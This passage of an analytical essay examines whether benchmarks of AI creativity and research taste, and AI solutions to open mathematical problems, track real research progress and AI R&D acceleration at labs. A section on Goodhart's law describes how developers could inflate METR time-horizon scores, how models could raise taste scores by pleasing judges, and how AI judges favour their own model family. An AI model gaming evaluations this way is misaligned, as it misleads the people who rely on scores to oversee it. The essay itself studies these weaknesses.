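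djbinder also tested the common belief that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The figure for OpenAI's October release is almost the same, at 78 of 372. In July, Romik had predicted that for at least a year AI's breakthroughs would be fairly short and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The partial Riemann result, a general proof of 199 pages, appeared less than three months later. Open Problems mostly tests a model's ability to find such objects, so it now covers only a small part of what AI does in mathematics.

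### New ideas and new combinations

Epoch AI wrote in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results had so far applied known techniques, and that inventing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward. Bloom made the same distinction by describing mathematical knowledge as a shape that has grown in spikes, because mathematicians specialise so narrowly. He said AI is good at filling the gaps between the spikes, and asked whether it could also extend the outer boundary.

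Filling gaps can still be creative in Boden's sense of combining familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. The unit distance proof used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant field that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the proof to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Its critics and admirers could be disagreeing only about whether to call the model's work new, not about what the model did.

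Astra's proof of problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, shows how thin the line can be. A tree is a connected network without loops. The conjecture says that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every possible tree with k points. The proof considers every ordering of the points and counts the links from the first point to the others. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! orderings, so if the network has m links, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Astra proved that if some tree with k points is missing, the total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Therefore

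2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

and any network with more links than this must contain the tree. Counting one collection in two ways is among the oldest methods in combinatorics. Yet nobody had found the right collection to count in more than sixty years, and Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant".

Repeated attempts on the same problem also produced different ideas. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among Astra's four proofs for problem 126, and three among its six disproofs for problem 74. One might expect less variety from models that give nearly the same list of words every time, although a proof leaves a model less room to repeat its usual answer.

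Mathematicians' reactions to the October results mostly describe new combinations of existing ideas. Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from another field. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he says he found this trick, and two papers that develop it, in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and he calls both solutions "deeply creative". The partial Riemann result includes a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers by filtering out others, but Leech and colleagues note that the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

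On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude models. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This seems to be a "human + AI" result under Epoch AI's definitions, but Alpöge's account doesn't make clear who had the decisive ideas. The proof is in Lean, which establishes that it is correct but not whether its techniques are new.

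Epoch AI's statement from July may already be out of date, but a list of solved problems isn't enough to show that. Specialists have to compare each proof with earlier work, which takes time. Adamczewski and Bloom say this even of problem 571, and they could not yet describe how it relates to existing research.

### Solving and understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians value a hard problem largely for what they learn while working on it, and a proof that nobody has understood teaches them little.

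There are signs of such harm. Noga Alon, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that he no longer tries to solve them because AI has made it pointless. Bloom complained of 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system has written and checked and that no person will ever read.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) responded to a different protest, from a group that condemned OpenAI's October release because mathematicians had not asked for the work. He compared this objection to G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested his strange new identities. Aaronson also wants to keep human understanding central, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in the 372 papers would use them to do all sorts of new things.

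The unit distance result supports his view. Mathematicians improved on it within weeks, and four of them, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture. Bloom also reworked Astra's disproof of problem 1 in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), an approach he found more natural. In these cases, the AI solution prompted human understanding rather than replacing it.

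The medallists' argument does hold as an objection to the benchmarks, though, because a model's score doesn't depend on whether anyone reads its proofs.

### An unlimited supply of problems

Tao (2026) warned in September that AI was using up good open problems faster than mathematicians could replace them. He compared the situation to a shortage of drinking water in a region surrounded by ocean. Anyone can invent open problems, such as finding an extremely remote digit of pi, but mathematicians would learn nothing from solving nearly all of them.

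In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) present a benchmark that generates unlimited new problems and uses programs to check the answers. They say it tests "valid creativity", the ability to produce solutions that are original and provably correct.

Each problem is a law about an operation, written ⋄, that combines two elements of a set to give a third. Ordinary addition, for example, satisfies the law x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. A set with only one element satisfies every law, so the question is whether any larger set satisfies the given one. A program could find a finite example by trying larger and larger sets, so the benchmark includes only laws that no finite set with more than one element satisfies. The model must either prove that the law forces all elements to be equal or construct an infinite set that satisfies it.

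To rule out finite sets, the generator uses a difference between finite and infinite ones. A rule that sends different elements of a finite set to different elements of that set must reach every element, but in an infinite set it may miss some. For example, adding 1 to each of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on never gives the same result twice, but it never gives 0. The generator adds the assumption that the rules within a law reach every element. If a program can then prove that all elements are equal, any set with more than one element that satisfies the law must be infinite.

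A model can't write out an infinite set, so it submits a short list of equations that describes one. A program checks that the equations imply the law without forcing all elements to be equal. Most failures came from equations that were too strong. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini proposed y ⋄ (x ⋄ y) = x and x ⋄ (z ⋄ y) = x ⋄ y, which imply the law. But for any element t, the first equation gives t = y ⋄ (t ⋄ y), and the second turns the right-hand side into y ⋄ y. Every element therefore equals y ⋄ y, so the set has only one element.

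Xie and colleagues tested o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which were all old models by then. The best result was 14%, from o3, which solved 9 of 63 easy laws with hints and only one of those nine again in a second run. A simple search solved all 63 in under five seconds, so these laws don't require creativity. No model solved any of the 25 laws that standard theorem-proving programs had failed to solve.

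The hard laws come closer to what the benchmark is meant to measure, but they have the same weakness as Epoch AI's Open Problems. Each law has a definite answer, but there may be no proof or list of equations short enough for anyone to find, or simple enough for the checker to handle. Xie and colleagues could not settle 4,027 of the 4,141 laws that remained after screening with any program they tried. A model may fail on all of these for reasons other than a lack of creativity.

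The bigger difficulty, which Tao described, is that the generator makes each new law by lengthening an old one, rather than using laws that mathematicians chose because the answers would matter. The project did settle one question that mathematicians had left open, about whether an infinite set satisfies a particular law with five operations. Two conventional theorem provers found the answer without help from a language model.

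## Whether the scores track progress in real research

Solving an open problem is research, but listing unrelated words, judging proposals and predicting citations are only proxies for it. People mostly care about these proxies because they infer that a model's higher score on a test of creativity or taste means AI is closer to doing research unaided. That inference holds only if taste makes a real difference to the pace of research and the scores rise along with what AI systems achieve at work.

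### How taste could multiply research output

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of how AI might come to automate its own development, argues that taste matters because computing power is scarce. The researchers who built TastyBench make the same argument. AI research needs chips, as well as people, to test each idea. Once AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, a laboratory will have more experiments ready than its chips can run. AI 2027 predicts sharply diminishing returns at that point unless laboratories get better at choosing experiments.

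Suppose two laboratories each run 1,000 experiments a month, and 5% prove useful at one and 10% at the other. The laboratory with better taste gets 100 useful results instead of 50, and the other would need twice as many chips to match it.

Extra labour is a weaker substitute for taste. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which labour and computing power matter about equally for finding better algorithms:

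progress ∝ √(labour × computing power)

A laboratory would need four times the labour to double its pace with the same chips. Doubling the value of its average experiment would also double its pace, without more staff or chips. The real gain would probably be smaller, because two useful results often improve the same thing.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without good taste. Ideas that change the field arrive years apart, and in between, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If AI does that work, people can spend most of their time choosing directions, and each person can steer far more research. This is compatible with the argument from AI 2027, since people would still supply the taste and their judgement would become the scarce input.

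### What the laboratories measure

OpenAI's figures mostly measure how well agents carry out work that somebody else has chosen. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model. Both are engineering tasks, so the difference is not between routine work and work that requires taste.

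Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and they presumably keep back many they expect an agent to fail. They may also hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23% to 46% would understate the improvement.

OpenAI's earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), explains how the company rated such tasks in September. An AI agent classified the outcomes, and OpenAI left out those that remained uncertain. If OpenAI left out 30 of 100 outcomes and 46% of the other 70 were successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote, so OpenAI's success rates provide little evidence about taste.

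Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and AI judges tend to favour work by models from their own family. Even if the ratings are fair, the estimate doesn't show whether Claude made good choices in the work it led.

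Anthropic has also tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Each model was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and the newer Claude Mythos Preview won 64%, a difference of about two standard errors if the two sets of verdicts are independent. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, a score of 50% does not show that a model matches researchers in general, and a model that scores 64% could still lose most comparisons at ordinary moments. Anthropic therefore uses the test to compare models over time, not to compare them with people.

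Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), published in October. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a leader of the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark is a later opinion, so it does not necessarily contradict the October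 measurements, but it makes them harder to rely on.

At Anthropic, by contrast, METR found a large speed-up. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities have advanced about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which describes the redactions, also notes that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations.

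If the estimate is right, AI must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as productive. Capabilities also depend on the computing power used in training, so Cotra estimates that progress in algorithms must have become two to three times as fast. Squaring those numbers, as the formula above requires, gives a four- to ninefold increase in effective labour. Cotra raises this to roughly tenfold because easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate a twelvefold increase, though people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

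### Why the abilities are getting harder to measure

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, were doubling about every 3.6 months. It also reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

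Early in the year, a METR employee predicted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that colleagues might struggle to create software tasks hard enough to measure agents through the end of 2026. By spring, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, which it described as near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

Comparing models with people costs more as the horizon grows. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will go from 27 hours to a working month of 160 hours in about nine months. To time three people on each of ten such tasks, an evaluator would have to pay for 4,800 hours of skilled work, and the models might have improved before anyone finished. Models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimisation tasks, so those people's scores are no longer a useful upper benchmark.

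Harder-to-score tasks avoid that ceiling, but somebody has to judge the answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tasks from METR. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first result is striking, but it would be easier to interpret if we knew how many human designs the same staff would reject when judging blind. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well.

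### Looking for a change in the rate of discovery

Instead of using tests, one could check whether people are discovering things faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) does this by comparing public records from before and after January 2026. The evidence was clearest in computer security. The maintainers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. For the encryption library OpenSSL, the count rose from 6 to 39 by early August. But these totals count trivial and severe flaws equally. One security company found that the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers had used grew by only 10%, although attacks can lag behind disclosure by months or years.

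METR thought that mathematical discovery had probably accelerated but found this hard to show. New preprints in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but that doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Lists of open problems that mathematicians drew up in advance are a better guide to importance, but they are short and their problems are rarely solved. For example, Ben Green's list of 100 open problems had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. Three more problems were solved, one of them only in part, in roughly the first eight months of 2026. If the earlier rate had continued, the chance of three or more solutions in a period that long would have been about 13%.

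The much longer list of Erdős problems has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't reliably show when people solved each problem. METR had to guess the dates from the years of the papers the list cites, and the resulting series speeds up in 2024 for no clear reason. Without a reliable human rate to compare against, nobody can say exactly how much AI has sped up solutions. METR's doubt about whether there was any acceleration at all is now out of date, since 32 of the 100 most-mentioned open problems were solved in the six months to early December.

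METR's most puzzling result is that it found no clear acceleration in any of seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, although AI had contributed records to two of them. The measures included the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard, the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, and the speed of software that solves scheduling and similar problems. The result is puzzling because optimisations are easy to check automatically and models do very well on optimisation benchmarks. When Anthropic asks its models to speed up the code that trains a small model, Mythos Preview averages a 52-fold improvement, whereas a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

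High scores had therefore not yet led to visibly faster public progress, even where both are easy to measure. METR suggests several possible reasons. Laboratories may keep their best improvements secret, or people may have spent far more on AI searches for security flaws than for faster algorithms. After years of work by experts, a public record also has less room for improvement than a benchmark's starting code, which may explain some of the difference.

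### Strong mathematics and weak taste

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. On TASTE, where guessing scores 50%, the best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60%. TASTE covered only models released by July, so it did not include GPT-6 Astra. But the contrast also appears within the Claude Fable family, because METR's August note credits Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable with a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomial equations.

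Proving theorems and judging proposals may be separate abilities. People show similar splits, which Kahneman and Klein called fractionated expertise. Proving a theorem takes long chains of exact steps, which have little to do with guessing what a field needs. METR's results on evaluation design and philosophical arguments fit this explanation, since those tasks also call for judgement. The explanation also fits the finding that models could partly detect the novelty TASTE's researchers valued but did not use it when choosing.

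Unreliable labels could produce the same gap. Suppose a share a of the labels name the truly better proposal, and a model identifies that proposal with probability q. The model's expected score is

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If the labels identify the better proposal 87% of the time (a = 0.87), as the researchers' estimated agreement implies, a model that recognised the better proposal 98% of the time would score about 86%. A model that scored 60% would be recognising it about 64% of the time (q = 0.64). Random errors in the labels therefore explain only a small part of the gap. The researchers' individual preferences could explain more. Two researchers supplied 71% of the labels, and a model that disagreed with them about what makes a project worthwhile would score badly even if its choices would have led to better research.

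A third explanation is that reinforcement learning is easy to apply when a program can check a proof or run code, but hard to apply when nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was sound. Models have improved quickly when researchers trained them on feedback closer to taste, such as citations or the results of past experiments. But the optimisation records show that progress can be slow even when results are easy to check.

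Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* that people confuse being worse at something with not improving at it. He thinks models are only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, though research taste may be improving more slowly than most. For example, he cites a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research in which models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

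Todd also gives the example of TasteVal, in which a model designs experiments to improve something, such as how a model is trained for a particular task. Better designs reach the same performance with less computing power, so the score is similar to the multiplier in the two-laboratory example. Scores began to rise faster around the start of 2026, about when METR's estimates show AI research accelerating. The timing suggests a link, but it is weak evidence because models were improving at so many things that year.

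A few experiments would help to separate the explanations:

- **Carry out both proposals** in a sample of TASTE's pairs. If the models' choices led to better results as often as the researchers' did, the labels would be at fault.
- **Ask researchers at other organisations to rate the same proposals.** If models agreed with the new raters much more than with the old ones, their low scores would mostly reflect the tastes of the original panel.
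- **Train a model on expert judgements in several fields** and test it with new raters in another. A large gain in the new field would suggest that models had lacked training. A gain only in the fields it trained on would suggest narrower, separate skills.
- **Give TASTE to Claude Opus 5.5**, which beat human experts on TasteVal. It is newer than any model that TASTE covered, so at present nobody can tell whether it did well because the ground truth was better or because the model was.

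For now, the most likely main cause of the gap seems to be that training concentrates on checkable tasks, though the labels also seem to make the gap look larger than it is. Carrying out the proposals would test this best, but it is by far the most expensive of the four tests.

### When developers train towards a test

A taste test becomes more useful to developers as it gets better, and the more they use it to guide training, the less its scores mean. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people make it a target. A score reflects both the ability that evaluators care about and skills that help only on that test. Suppose general judgement varies between models with a standard deviation of 1 and the test-specific skill with a standard deviation of s, independently. The score then correlates with judgement at

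1 / √(1 + s²)

which is 0.89 if s is 0.5. If some developers then train on the test's kind of question and others do not, s might rise to 2, and the correlation would fall to 0.45. Every developer's scores could go up while the ranking became less informative.

*How to game the METR plot* shows that inflating a model's score on METR's time-horizon measure might have taken little effort. An early version of the measure drew most of its tasks from a collection that publishes a description of each one. Only six tasks fell in the range of two to four hours, so each additional success would have raised the success rate in that range by 17 percentage points. Most of the six were cybersecurity contests, and a developer who trained a model on such contests could have extended its apparent horizon without making it better at long tasks in general. METR adopted a new set of tasks in January 2026 and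 added harder ones in November.

Tests of taste are even easier to game, because no independent check limits how much a model can raise its score by pleasing the judges. The citation predictor that Tong and colleagues used as a reward has the same weakness.

### What AI can do without much taste

An AI system with a low taste score may still be able to do research. The models that TASTE tested in 2026 could barely tell which safety proposals an expert would prefer. In April of that year, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. People had chosen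 the problem and the scoring rule, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, but the agents designed every experiment themselves.

The agents could try an idea, see the score and try another, which a model taking TASTE cannot do. Repeated attempts can make up for poor choices. If 5% of a system's experiments prove useful, compared with 10% of a person's, the system still produces more useful experiments as long as it runs more than twice as many. Within a company, people can also supply the judgement that the system lacks, which may be how Anthropic's progress could roughly double while models still did badly on tests of taste.

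Making many attempts works less well when each one is expensive. A laboratory may get only one chance at the main training run for its next large model, so it can't make up for a bad decision by trying a thousand others. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale systems up. Testing AI on decisions like these would give much better evidence of whether it could run a research programme unaided, but an evaluator would have to pay to carry out each option to learn which was right.
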